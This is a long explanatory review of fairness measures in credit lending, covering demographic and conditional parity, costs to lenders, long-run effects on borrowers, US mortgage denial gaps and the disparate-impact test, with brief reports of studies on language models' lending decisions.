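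One study tested six types of credit model for gender fairness, using 1,000 German consumer loans, 310 to women and 690 to men. About 35% of the women and 28% of the men defaulted. All six models failed the test when gender was an input. When gender was removed, only a neural network still failed.

With this number of men and women and an approval rate of about 75%, a model could pass with a gap of nearly 6 points. The results also depended on technical choices that a lender might consider routine. A decision tree without gender passed easily, but a second tree failed, even though it differed only in the range of settings the researchers searched during training.

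To repair the second tree, they gave every applicant the same value for one variable, left the rest of the model alone and repeated the test. Six variables could each reverse the result, including savings, the length of the loan and whether the applicant had a telephone. They compared this with dropping the variable and retraining the model. The table shows some of the results:

| Change to the tree | p-value for approval gap | AUC | Cost index |
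|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| Treat everyone as having no telephone | 0.52 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| Drop telephone and retrain | 0.10 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| Treat every loan as being for a new car | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| Drop loan purpose and retrain | 0.03 | 0.78 | 1.26 |
| Treat every loan as lasting 8 months | 0.58 | 0.72 | 1.85 |
| Drop current account status and retrain | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.73 |

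The model fails if the p-value is below 0.05. The cost index is twice the approval rate among defaulters plus the refusal rate among repayers, so lower is better.

Dropping a variable didn't always help, because the retrained model could pick up the same information from other variables. Fixing the telephone variable worked well because it was only weakly related to default. Fixing the loan-length variable removed useful information and raised the cost index by 56%.

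The 12 fixes raised the lender's costs by an average of 11.5% to 14.5%, depending on how much worse a default was than a wrong refusal. But the new-car fix lowered costs by 9%. A fairness condition can't improve a model that is already as profitable as possible, so the second tree can't have been. The first tree had passed the test with an AUC of 0.89 and a cost index of 0.77, better than any of the repaired versions, so a lender with both trees would have done best to choose the first.

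The researchers got these German results by testing the models on the same loans they had used to fit them, which makes a model look more accurate than it would be on new applicants. They avoided this problem with a larger set of Taiwanese credit card data, fitting the models to 17,408 clients and testing them on another 8,575. Most models passed. One that failed, built from many small decision trees, passed once they gave every client the same bill amount, and its cost index rose by only 3%. Gender had little connection with default in these data, so there was less of a gap to close.

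### Language models as loan officers

*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open language models on loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. The models included members of the LLaMA 3 and Gemma 2 families and two smaller models, called FinMA, adapted for finance. In the basic test, each model received an applicant's details as text, with no examples of earlier decisions.

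The largest gap between men's and women's approval rates was 13 points, for one of the FinMA models on the German data, and all the others were 7 points or less. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that the researchers trained on each country's data, had gaps of 2 to 4 points.

Small gaps weren't a sign of good decisions. Most of the language models predicted less accurately than the logistic regression, and they often approved or refused everyone, which produces a difference of zero. This is probably why the smaller LLaMA base model had no gap in any of the three countries. On the US data, one Gemma model's approval rates differed by only 4 points overall but by 17 points among applicants who would have repaid.

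The model could also make different decisions from the same details depending on whether it received them as a list of fields or as an ordinary sentence. Adding two to eight examples generally improved accuracy but narrowed the gaps in some cases and widened them in others.

The test samples were too small for precise comparisons between models. Each was a fifth of its data set, so the German sample had 200 applicants, about 62 of them women. If a model approved half the applicants, its measured gap would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so even the 13-point gap could be due to chance. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current models.

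### Why the estimates differ

The cost of equal approval rates falls faster than the difference in repayment between the groups. Suppose that repayment probabilities vary evenly within each band of the running example, and that group B's are 10 points lower than group A's instead of 20. The cost then falls from 50 to 12.5. Each cut-off moves only half as far, so the lender changes its decision on half as many people, and those people are closer to break-even.

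The cost also depends on the lender's payoffs. If a default cost the lender 8 instead of 3, the break-even cut-off would be 80%. The lender would approve 200 people in group A and nobody in group B, for a profit of 200. With equal approval rates, it could make at most 100, by approving 100 people in each group. The applicants and the 33-point gap would be the same as before, but closing the gap would cost half the profit instead of a tenth. The size of default losses probably helps to explain the high cost in the FICO study, where a default costs 4.6 times what a repaid loan earns. In Kozodoi and colleagues' calculations, the two amounts are almost equal.

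A small tolerance saves a lot of money, because the last part of the gap is the most expensive to close. With the original payoffs and an even spread within bands, a lender allowed to leave a 10-point gap would lose about 25 instead of 50. Researchers who count a model as fair once its gap is no longer statistically significant also allow a tolerance, and the size of that tolerance depends on how many people are in the data.

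Most of these estimates also leave out the people lenders refused. The German data, for example, cover only customers who received a loan. The FICO data have less of this problem because they include defaults on any account.

In the running example, a lender would underestimate the cost of equal approval rates if it used only its own loan records. Suppose it used a single cut-off of 60% last year and made 600 loans. Everyone in those records was worth lending to, so it could approve all of them, have a gap of zero and keep its whole profit of 500. It would conclude that parity costs nothing, when the true cost is still 50, because the records leave out everyone it refused.

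## Do equal approval rates help the borrowers they are meant to help?

Equal approval rates bring more loans to the group that was getting fewer, but a loan doesn't always help the borrower. When the lender in the running example equalises its approval rates, 100 more people in group B get a loan and 45 of them default. A default damages the borrower's credit record and makes the next loan harder to get. If the harm to those 45 outweighs what the other 55 gain by repaying, the policy leaves group B worse off on average.

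### How extra loans change a group's average score

Liu and colleagues turned this concern into a model with one round of lending. They judge a policy by what it does to each group's average credit score. A borrower who repays gains u points, a borrower who defaults loses d points, and a refused applicant's score stays the same. The expected change for a borrower with repayment probability R is therefore:

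uR − d(1 − R)

The expected change in score has the same form as the lender's expected profit and is zero at R = d/(u + d). In their simulation, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above 67%. A borrower with a 75% chance gains about 19 points on average, and one with a 55% chance loses about 26.

The change in the group's average is the sum of these expected changes for everyone approved, divided by the size of the whole group. Liu and colleagues plot it against the group's approval rate and call the result the outcome curve. Because the lender approves the most reliable applicants first, each further loan adds less than the one before, and the curve eventually turns down. The table shows the curve for group B with two different penalties for default:

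| Loans in group B | Approval rate | Average change, default costs 75 points | Average change, default costs 150 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | +6.3 | +3.1 |
| 200 (single cut-off) | 33% | +10.0 | +2.5 |
| 300 (equal approval rates) | 50% | +11.3 | −1.9 |
| 400 | 67% | +10.0 | −10.0 |
| 500 | 83% | +6.3 | −21.9 |
| 600 | 100% | 0 | −37.5 |

A policy causes **active harm** if the group's average score falls. It causes **relative harm** if the average ends up lower than it would under the lender's most profitable policy, even if it rises.

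With the smaller penalty, equal approval rates help group B, whose average rises by 11.3 points instead of 10. Relative harm begins only above 400 loans. With the larger penalty, the same 100 extra loans turn group B's gain of 2.5 points into a loss of 1.9, which is active harm. Group A's average would rise by 20.6 points instead of 20, because the people the lender now refuses would have lost a little on average. Equal approval rates would therefore leave the groups' average scores further apart than the single cut-off would.

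### When over-lending is likely

Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising lender never lowers a group's average score, provided that every loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. They consider this assumption mild. A lender can lose the whole loan on a default but earns only interest on a repayment, so it has reason to be more cautious than the borrower. The assumption fails in the running example when a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points, because the lender approves people with a 65% chance of repaying, whose expected score then falls. Group B's average still rises under the single cut-off, since the 75% band gains more than the 65% band loses.

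Demographic parity has no such guarantee. The danger is greatest for small groups, because the shared approval rate stays close to the one that suits the larger group. If group B made up a tiny share of applicants, the shared rate would be about 67%, and B's average would fall by 10 points under the larger penalty.

Equal opportunity can also cause over-lending, though Liu and colleagues identify conditions under which demographic parity causes active harm and equal opportunity doesn't. In other cases, equal opportunity makes the lender approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would have without the constraint, which demographic parity never does.

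Extra loans are more likely to help if the lender has underestimated the group. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that everyone in group B is 20 percentage points more likely to repay than the records suggest. The 100 extra borrowers then have a 75% chance of repaying instead of 55%. Even with the larger penalty, B's average score would rise by 20.6 points with equal approval rates, compared with 17.5 without them.

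### The simulation with 2003 credit scores

Liu and colleagues ran their model on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, keeping only the data on Black and white people. They set the population at 18% Black and 82% white. The scores run from 300 to 850, and Liu and colleagues used the 75-point gain and 150-point loss described above.

They first assumed that a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, so the bank breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. Under demographic parity, the bank lent to so many Black applicants that their average score fell. Profit maximisation and equal opportunity had similar effects on the group's average, and neither lowered it. When they assumed that a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, none of the three policies lowered the group's average score.

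Equal rates do less damage when defaults cost the bank more, because a stricter bank also lends to fewer people in the majority group, which lowers the shared approval rate. The same thing happens in the earlier example where a default costs the lender 8 instead of 3. Parity costs the lender half its profit, but group B gets 100 loans instead of none, and its average rises by 3.1 points even with the larger penalty for default.

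Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender that wants to help a group should aim for the highest point on that group's outcome curve, subject to a limit on lost profit. With the smaller penalty, the lender would make 300 loans in group B, as under demographic parity, but could keep all 400 loans in group A and lose 25 in profit instead of 50. With the larger penalty, it would make only 100 loans in group B, fewer than it would make to maximize profit. This method optimizes only for a high average score, which is a different goal from wide access to credit.

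### Lending over many rounds

A single round of lending can't show whether the groups eventually become equal. Several models cover repeated rounds, and in some of them demographic parity makes the groups equal.

*Dynamic fairness* (2019) studies an institution that accepts a fixed number of people in each round. A group's average score in the next round is (1 − α) times its current average plus β times its acceptance rate. If acceptance rates are equal, both groups gain the same amount, so the gap between their averages shrinks by the fraction α every round. If α were 10%, a 20-point gap would fall below 10 points after seven rounds. Eventually the groups have the same average and the same cut-off, and demographic parity no longer conflicts with choosing the best candidates. But the formula counts only acceptances, so if it were applied to lending, a loan that defaults would help the group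 as much as one that is repaid.

The results are more mixed in *From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality*, which tracks the share of each group that is qualified. In every round, some qualified people stay qualified and some unqualified people become qualified, at rates that depend on whom the institution selected from their group. Demographic parity can equalize groups that would otherwise have stayed unequal, but sometimes the qualified share ends up lower in both groups than before. It can also prevent groups from becoming equal when they would have done so without it. The paper also finds conditions under which the groups become equal and the qualified share rises in both.

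Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, reach a more favourable conclusion about fairness rules. In their model, a group's average repayment probability in the next round is:

β × approval rate × repayment rate among the approved + ν × refusal rate

In their examples, β is 0.99 and ν is 0.2, so refusals move the group towards a 20% chance of repaying. A loan therefore helps the group if the borrower's chance of repaying is above about 20%, compared with 67% in Liu and colleagues' simulation.

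This difference reverses the result in the running example. Under Williams and Kolter's formula, the single cut-off would leave group A with an average repayment probability of 59% and group B with 36%, widening the gap from 20 points to 23. Equal approval rates would leave them at 52% and 42%, narrowing the gap to 10 points. Both groups' averages fall in this first round because the lender refuses so many people.

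Williams and Kolter also consider a lender that accepts early losses on a group if it expects to recover them later. In one example, a group that starts with an average of at least 76% rises to about 98%, while a group that starts lower settles at 62% because investing in it isn't worthwhile for the lender. They prove that the groups converge if the lender has to follow demographic parity, equal opportunity or a common cut-off, as long as its interest rate isn't too high.

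They then simulated Black and white borrowers with the 2003 credit data. Without a fairness rule, the white group became much better off and the Black group stagnated. Demographic parity harmed the white group at first, but both groups ended up better off than they started. A common cut-off also made the groups equal but left both worse off.

The convergence depends on the lender predicting equally well for both groups. Williams and Kolter prove that, apart from trivial cases, the groups never become equal if the lender's estimates are less informative for one of them. Lenders with thin credit files on one group have this problem. Williams and Kolter chose the model for its simplicity and don't claim that it fits any particular data.

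Refused applicants may also stop applying. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates this by making groups apply less often when they see many refusals. When the lender aimed for equal opportunity, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. A lender that aimed to equalise the groups' wealth served nearly everyone and kept two-thirds of the maximum profit. The simulation didn't test equal approval rates. It also couldn't show harm from over-lending, because a simulated default costs the lender money but leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged.

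*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates a lender that sees repayment only for the applicants it approves, and reports that fairness rules designed for a single round of decisions fail to produce fairness over time. The paper's method, which accounts for the missing outcomes, achieved the same fairness as a method with access to every applicant's outcome.

### When a fairer policy becomes cheaper for the lender

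Lending to more people can also change what the lender earns from them later. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies a lender whose applicants return after its first decisions have changed their scores, and looks for cases where a fairer policy costs more at first but less when the applicants return.

Suppose an applicant has exactly a 60% chance of repaying, so the lender in the running example expects neither a profit nor a loss on the first loan. Suppose also that repaying it would raise the applicant's chance of repaying a second loan to 70%, giving the lender an expected profit of 0.5 on that loan. If the applicant defaults, the lender refuses the second application and loses nothing more. Approving the first loan therefore adds 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, to the lender's expected profit in the second round, while refusing it adds nothing. Valdrighi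 and colleagues prove that, if repaying makes borrowers better risks, a lender judged by its second-round profit gains by setting its first cut-off slightly below break-even.

This favours a policy, called Rawlsian, of raising the lowest approval rate of any group. Demographic parity can also involve lowering the better-off group's approval rate, which costs the lender the later profit from the people it refuses. The fairer policy is cheaper only if the gain from one group outweighs the loss from the other. The group that started behind must also not get so far ahead that a new gap opens.

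Valdrighi and colleagues tested both aims on the 2003 credit data, with Black people making up 12% of applicants. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. Scores changed as in Liu and colleagues' simulation, except that a refusal also lowered the applicant's score by 50 points. Under the Rawlsian aim, the lender could lower the score it required of Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and do better in the second round. When the aim was to close the gap, the required score for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700, and the lender did best by giving fairness no weight.

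Even the favourable result leaves out the lender's loss in the first round. The lender in the running example expects to lose 0.25 on an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying. If repaying raised that chance to 65%, the second round would return 0.14 on average, so the lender would still expect a loss after two rounds.

The lender can also appear to gain because its borrowers have become worse risks. This happens if it counts refusing someone who would have repaid as a mistake, as it does when it measures accuracy. Suppose it lends to someone with a 45% chance of repaying. The borrower defaults, which lowers their chance of repaying another loan to 20%. If the lender refuses their next application, it has a 20% chance of being wrong instead of 45%, so its decisions look more accurate.

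In an extreme simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, repaying adds nothing to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 150 points. As the lender gave more weight to fairness, its later accuracy improved, but Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell. The same policies never increased the lender's profit.

The interests of lender and borrower can still coincide. If a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even when the chance of repayment is 83%, while the borrower's credit score can be expected to rise when that chance is above 67%. Loans to people between those two points would raise their scores on average and could make them profitable customers later.

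### The way back from a refusal

A lender with equal approval rates still refuses people in both groups, and the prospects of those refused depend partly on how much they would have to change to get a loan. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) calls this effort and defines it as the smallest change in characteristics such as income and debt that would lead to approval, with more weight on characteristics that are harder to change.

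In the running example, equal approval rates leave refused applicants in both groups equally far below their cut-off on average. Under the single cut-off, refused applicants in group A are on average 10 percentage points below it, and those in group B are 20 points below. With separate cut-offs of 70% and 50%, both averages are 15 points. The averages match because the groups' repayment probabilities have the same spread, which may not be true of real applicants.

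Fang and colleagues used records of 9,195 US mortgages from 2018. About 93% of both women and men avoided serious arrears, and their average credit scores were almost identical, but women had lower incomes and smaller loans. One model approved women and men at almost exactly the same rate, but refused women needed more effort than refused men to get approved. Adding a penalty for this difference during training cut it by more than half, with little loss of accuracy. Another version, which accounted for how changing one characteristic affects others, cut the difference by over 90% but predicted less accurately.

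This is limited evidence about actual refusals, because everyone in the data had received a mortgage and the "refused" women and men were borrowers the model would have turned down. The difference also varied a lot across the five runs. A measure of the separation between women's and men's effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.125 with a standard deviation of 0.093. Fang and colleagues accept that a difference in effort isn't unfair in itself, since one group's refused applicants may be further from approval for reasons related to repayment.

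### What happened to people who got marginal loans

The simulations assume how much a loan helps or harms a borrower, but field studies can measure it. Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, studied a South African lender whose loan officers approved a random selection of applicants just below its usual standard. The borrowers benefited across a wide range of economic and well-being outcomes, even though interest rates in this market were around 200% a year. Karlan and Zinman also found some evidence that the loans were profitable, which would mean the lender's original cut-off was too strict.

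A similar experiment with small-business owners in Manila was less encouraging. Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, used credit scoring to assign loans at random among marginal applicants. The results didn't support the usual argument that such lending increases profits, business size and household spending.

In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues randomly encouraged people in the United States to take a credit-builder loan, a product meant to improve the borrower's credit record. The loan had no effect on credit scores on average, but it lowered scores for people who already had loans and raised them for those who didn't. A model with one fixed gain for repaying and one fixed loss for defaulting may not capture this difference.

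The study closest to Liu and colleagues' question comes from Paraguay, where a bank used an algorithm with a strict cut-off to lend to people it couldn't assess by traditional methods. Azevedo, Lafortune and colleagues (2019) compared applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. Those who qualified had lower credit scores later, as Liu and colleagues' model predicts for marginal borrowers when defaults are costly. But the applicants who answered questions about their finances reported significant economic benefits. If both findings are right, a policy that counts as active harm in the model could still leave people better off.

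These studies can't settle whether demographic parity helps a disadvantaged group. They measure the effects of wider access to credit, not of equal approval rates, and mostly for people near an existing cut-off. A parity rule may approve people much further below the cut-off, as it does for a small group with a low approval rate. The simulations also assume a 75-point gain and a 150-point loss, and in the running example, changing the loss alone can turn a benefit into harm. A lender could replace these assumptions with evidence by randomly approving a few applicants from each group at several distances below its cut-off, then tracking their credit scores and finances.

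## Can the comparison be limited to similar applicants?

Much of the case against demographic parity is that it compares people with different chances of repaying. Conditional demographic parity, also called conditional statistical parity, compares only applicants who share stated characteristics, such as an income band or a range of credit scores. If S is the band an applicant falls into, the condition is:

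P(D = 1 | G = A, S = s) = P(D = 1 | G = B, S = s), for every band s

An auditor calculates the approval gap in each band, then usually averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more applicants. The auditor can then compare the result with the raw gap, which is the ordinary demographic parity difference.

The lender in the running example uses a single cut-off of 60%, which produces a raw gap of 33 points but no gap within any band of repayment probability. The raw gap comes entirely from how the two groups are spread across the bands. If the lender equalises approval rates instead, the raw gap disappears, but a gap of 100 points in favour of B opens in the two bands from 50% to 70%. The single cut-off therefore satisfies conditional parity and equal approval rates violate it, which is in line with the critics' objection to equal approval rates.

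The comparison leaves out applicants who have no counterpart in the other group. In the running example, a third of each group is in bands with no applicants from the other group. Matching on more characteristics excludes more applicants, and the remaining comparisons rest on fewer people.

### When the two gaps point in opposite directions

The raw gap can even favour one group while the gap in every band favours the other, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose another lender has these results:

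| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 400 of 500 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 10 points in favour of B |
| Lower income | 20 of 100 (20%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 10 points in favour of B |
| All | 420 of 600 (70%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 30 points in favour of A |

Most of group B is in the band where the lender refuses most people. If the lender had approved group B at group A's rate within each band, it would have approved 180 of them, or 30%. The difference in incomes therefore accounts for a 40-point gap in favour of A, and the lender's treatment of people with similar incomes reduces that gap by 10 points.

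The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed in 1975. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) reprints figures for six departments, which together admitted 44% of men and 30% of women. But women had the higher admission rate in four of the six. Weighting each department's rates by its total number of applicants gives averages of 38% for men and 43% for women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

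### From explainable differences to a standard of evidence

Statisticians were making conditional comparisons long before algorithmic fairness was a field. In 2013 Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders brought the idea into work on automated decisions, separating the part of a disparity that a legitimate factor explains from the part it doesn't. Makhlouf and colleagues recount that Žliobaitė's 2015 survey distinguished absolute measures of discrimination from conditional ones, which allow for legitimate explanations. The 2017 work on pretrial detention examined conditional statistical parity alongside ordinary parity.

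*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* proposes a related measure, conditional demographic disparity, as a minimum standard of statistical evidence in European discrimination cases about automated systems. Within each band, it compares a group's share of approved applicants with its share of refused applicants. In the income example, group B makes up 36% of all approved applicants and 67% of all refused applicants, which suggests a disadvantage. But in the higher band it makes up 18% of the approved and 9% of the refused, and in the lower band 88% and 81%. The weighted averages across the bands are 53% of the approved and 45% of the refused, so the disadvantage disappears after accounting for income.

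Within a band, the two shares are equal exactly when the approval rates are equal. But the difference between the shares, like the covariance, also depends on the size of the group. If a minority makes up 2% of applicants and the approval rates are two-thirds and one-third, the shares differ by only 3 percentage points.

The paper still argues for this comparison over a cruder one it identifies in European case law, under which a decision is suspect if the protected group makes up most of the people who lose out. This cruder test gives smaller minorities less protection. Suppose a company has 100 white employees and 10 Black employees, and a decision harms all 10 Black employees. The company would only have to harm 10 of the white employees as well to avoid suspicion.

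The proposed measure gives the size of a disparity, and judges would reach the verdict and choose which characteristics to condition on. The paper advises against searching every combination of characteristics for a gap, because some will show one by chance. It recommends using the weighted average unless there was already a reason to suspect a gap in a particular group. However, a 20-point gap in one band can be offset in the average by a 20-point gap in the opposite direction in another band. Grazioso and colleagues instead report the largest gap in any band, which avoids this problem but is more affected by chance when bands are small.

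### What mortgage studies find

US mortgage lending has the best data for this kind of comparison. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most lenders to report their decisions along with applicants' race. Since 2018 they have also had to report applicants' debts and credit scores, which appear only in a confidential version of the data.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses the confidential data on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. All had gone through an automated underwriting system, a program that scores an application and recommends whether to approve it. These systems can't use race or neighbourhood, and lenders don't have to follow their recommendations. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants, a gap of 9 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded rates.

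García and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, covered more than 30 million applications for home purchases from 2018 to 2024, but without credit scores. In 2024 lenders refused 27.2% of Black applicants and 12.1% of white applicants. Both studies used regression, which estimates the gap that remains among applicants who are alike on the listed factors:

| Data | Factors held equal | Black–white gap in refusal rates |
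|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019, with credit scores | None | 9 points |
| | Automated recommendation | 4.3 points |
| | Recommendation, credit score, income, debt, loan size, property value, lender and others | 2 points |
| 2018–2024, without credit scores | None (2024 only) | 15 points |
| | Lender and recorded finances | 7.8 points |

The missing credit scores probably explain much of the difference between the 2-point and 7.8-point gaps. In the confidential data, Black applicants' average credit score was more than 40 points below white applicants'. The studies also cover different years and kinds of loan, so the comparison isn't exact. García and Garriga accept that their remaining gap probably reflects differences in credit scores, savings and job stability, as well as possible unequal treatment. They give two upper limits for the share of the gap that the recorded factors explain, 41% in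 the abstract and 30% in the introduction.

Matching applicants on income alone still leaves a large gap in refusal rates. Among applicants earning less than $50,000 in 2024, lenders refused nearly 60% of Black applicants and 37% of white ones. The gap was narrower above $200,000 but didn't disappear.

Even the 2-point gap doesn't directly measure discrimination, because applicants can differ in ways the data don't record. Bhutta and colleagues found evidence that they do. Among applicants with the same recorded finances, the automated systems recommended against Black applicants 1.5 points more often than against white applicants. The systems can't use race, so they must have been responding to something else, such as cash reserves.

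Bhutta and colleagues also compared the 100 largest lenders. Those that were stricter with white applicants had larger unexplained gaps, and the least strict had gaps close to zero. This pattern would be expected if strict lenders applied tougher standards to unrecorded risks. It is weaker evidence than the first test, because a lender that refuses more people has more chances to refuse them unfairly. However, the stricter lenders' loans also performed better than the recorded factors would predict. The researchers conclude that the remaining gap overstates unequal treatment, and they kept that conclusion in the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025. The first test doesn't help explain the smaller gaps for Hispanic applicants (1 point) and Asian applicants (1.4 points), for whom the automated systems showed almost no unexplained difference.

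A 1996 study by Munnell and colleagues used similarly detailed controls and found a remaining gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants in the early 1990s. Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the fall since then to better compliance with fair-lending law.

A small remaining gap shows that lenders make similar decisions about applicants with similar finances, but not that the other 7 points are fair. Bhutta and colleagues point out that discrimination elsewhere, such as in employment, may have contributed to the differences in credit scores and debts. They also leave open whether every standard the lenders apply is justified, particularly where the government bears most of the risk of default.

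Lenders can also influence the recorded finances. If loan officers helped white applicants document their income more thoroughly, Black applicants would appear to have more debt relative to income, and controlling for that ratio would hide the unequal help. Bhutta and colleagues looked for this in a survey of borrowers and found no clear sign of it.

### Who chooses the controls?

The table of mortgage results shows how much the answer depends on the controls, and a badly chosen control can hide discrimination completely. Suppose 500 of group A's 600 applicants live in the north of a city and 500 of group B's 600 live in the south. A lender approves 80% of applicants from the north and 20% from the south, whichever group they belong to. Overall, it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B. If people in both areas are equally likely to repay, the lender has no good reason for this gap, but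 an auditor who controls for postcode won't find it.

Redlining worked this way, with lenders refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods because of their residents' race. Chhun and colleagues list other characteristics that can stand in for ethnic origin, such as phone type and spending habits. Grazioso and colleagues regard the choice of controls as a moral judgement, comparable to a court's decision about whether a practice is justified.

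Statistics alone can't distinguish a legitimate explanation from a stand-in for group membership. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues tested conditional demographic disparity on three public data sets in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023). They controlled for education when predicting income, for past convictions when predicting reoffending, and for grades when predicting law school admission. Following Kamiran and colleagues, they looked for controls that were correlated with both the protected characteristic and the outcome, as a legitimate explanation would be. But postcode in the redlining example also has both correlations. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues say legal or subject experts should choose the controls, and that their own choices were arbitrary because they had no such experts.

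### Controlling for risk alone

One reply is to allow only controls that predict repayment. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, describe the two mistakes this has to avoid. Omitted-variable bias occurs when an auditor leaves out a relevant factor, as in mortgage studies without credit scores. Included-variable bias occurs when an auditor controls for an irrelevant one, as with the postcodes. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps:

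1. Estimate the quantity the decision-maker legitimately cares about, which for a lender would be each applicant's chance of repaying.
2. Measure the gap between groups while controlling for that estimate and nothing else.
3. Calculate how much the result could change if the estimate missed something important.

They demonstrated it on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and found that the usual tests could be misleading.

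In the redlining example, if everyone has the same chance of repaying, the second step puts all the applicants in one band and the 40-point gap reappears. Controlling for risk also gives a weak predictor only as much weight as its effect on repayment justifies. If 66% of northern applicants and 64% of southern ones would repay, postcode does predict repayment, so a simple yes-or-no test would allow it as a control. But such a small difference in risk wouldn't explain approval rates of 80% and 20% unless a great many applicants were close to the cut-off.

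A factor can also predict repayment only because it reveals group membership. If 70% of group A and 50% of group B would repay wherever they lived, 67% of applicants in the north would repay and 53% in the south. Postcode would predict repayment in the combined data but not within either group. An auditor can therefore check whether a factor predicts repayment within each group. Bhutta and colleagues quote the mortgage company Fannie Mae as saying that its automated system uses variables shown to predict delinquency "across all groups".

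The 2-point mortgage gap illustrates the third step. Suppose that, among applicants with the same recorded finances, having cash reserves lowers the chance of refusal by 10 points. Reserves would explain the whole gap if the share of applicants with reserves were 20 points lower among Black applicants than among white applicants. Someone who knows the market can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

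This comparison depends on an estimate of risk, which may be unreliable. An auditor can't just use the lender's own score, because a lender that applies one cut-off to everyone will have no gap among people with the same score, however inaccurate the score is. An independent estimate still depends on repayment records, which cover only approved borrowers and may be biased. In the earlier case where the records made everyone in group B look 20 points riskier than they were, comparing people with the same recorded risk gives a gap of zero. Comparing people with the same true risk gives gaps of 100 points in the 60–70% and 70–80% bands and none in the other four, for an average of 33 points, the same as the raw gap.

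An experiment can avoid the choice of controls by changing only an applicant's race. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang tested language models this way, varying race and credit score in real loan applications. They report in their abstract, reprinted in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, that the models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. This design is a good test of whether a system responds to race itself, but it would miss redlining by postcode, because the postcode stays the same when the race changes.

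### Does the model enlarge the gap?

Chhun and colleagues describe another way to take repayment into account without choosing any controls. The auditor compares the gap in a model's outputs with the gap in a reference figure, such as actual repayment. The model has amplified an existing disparity if the output gap is larger, passed it on if the two gaps are about equal, and reduced it if the output gap is smaller. They suggest that a lender should change how it trains the model or adjusts its outputs if the model amplified the disparity, and look at its data if the model only passed the disparity on.

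The lender in the running example has a 33-point gap in approvals and a 20-point gap in repayment, so its decisions enlarge the disparity by 13 points. Its model doesn't enlarge it, because the groups' average predicted probabilities differ by the same 20 points as their repayment rates. The extra 13 points come from the cut-off, which turns a 55% chance of repaying into a refusal and a 65% chance into an approval. Retraining the model wouldn't help, and an auditor should run the test on the scores and the decisions separately.

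The same lender satisfies conditional parity, because it treats people with the same chance of repaying alike. But group B has 42% of the applicants who would repay (300 of 720) and receives 33% of the loans, since many of its repayers are in bands that the lender refuses. Conditional parity will be more persuasive to someone who cares about consistent treatment of individuals, while someone who cares about a group's access to credit will prefer to compare its share of loans with its share of repayers.

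The gap in approval rates also depends on the cut-off. At 30%, the lender would approve everyone in group A and 83% of group B, a gap of 17 points, so the disparity would appear to shrink. At 90%, the gap would also be 17 points, but the lender would approve nobody in group B.

The reference figure matters just as much. A lender that looked only at its approved borrowers would see a repayment gap of 10 points and conclude that it had enlarged the gap by 23 points. Chhun and colleagues also allow the auditor to use outside data or a corrected version of the outcome. In the example with biased records, the true repayment gap is zero, so the lender has created all 33 points of the approval gap.

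## Do lending law and supervisors ask for equal approval rates?

US law has never given lenders a general duty to approve every group at the same rate. For almost fifty years, a gap in approval rates could instead prompt a court or supervisor to examine how a lender made its decisions. Since July 2026, the main federal regulation on credit discrimination has no longer treated unintended effects as unlawful, though housing law and several states' laws still do. Supervisors in the EU, the UK and Singapore also look at differences between groups, but they don't require equal approval rates.

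### The three steps of the US test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other characteristics. Treating people differently because of their group, known as disparate treatment, clearly breaches the Act. The dispute is about disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it burdens one group more without sufficient justification.

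From 1977 to 2026, Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised disparate impact as the "effects test". NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reprints the old official commentary. It amounts to three questions:

1. Does the practice have a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group?
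2. Does it meet a legitimate business need?
3. Could the lender reasonably meet that need as well by less disparate means?

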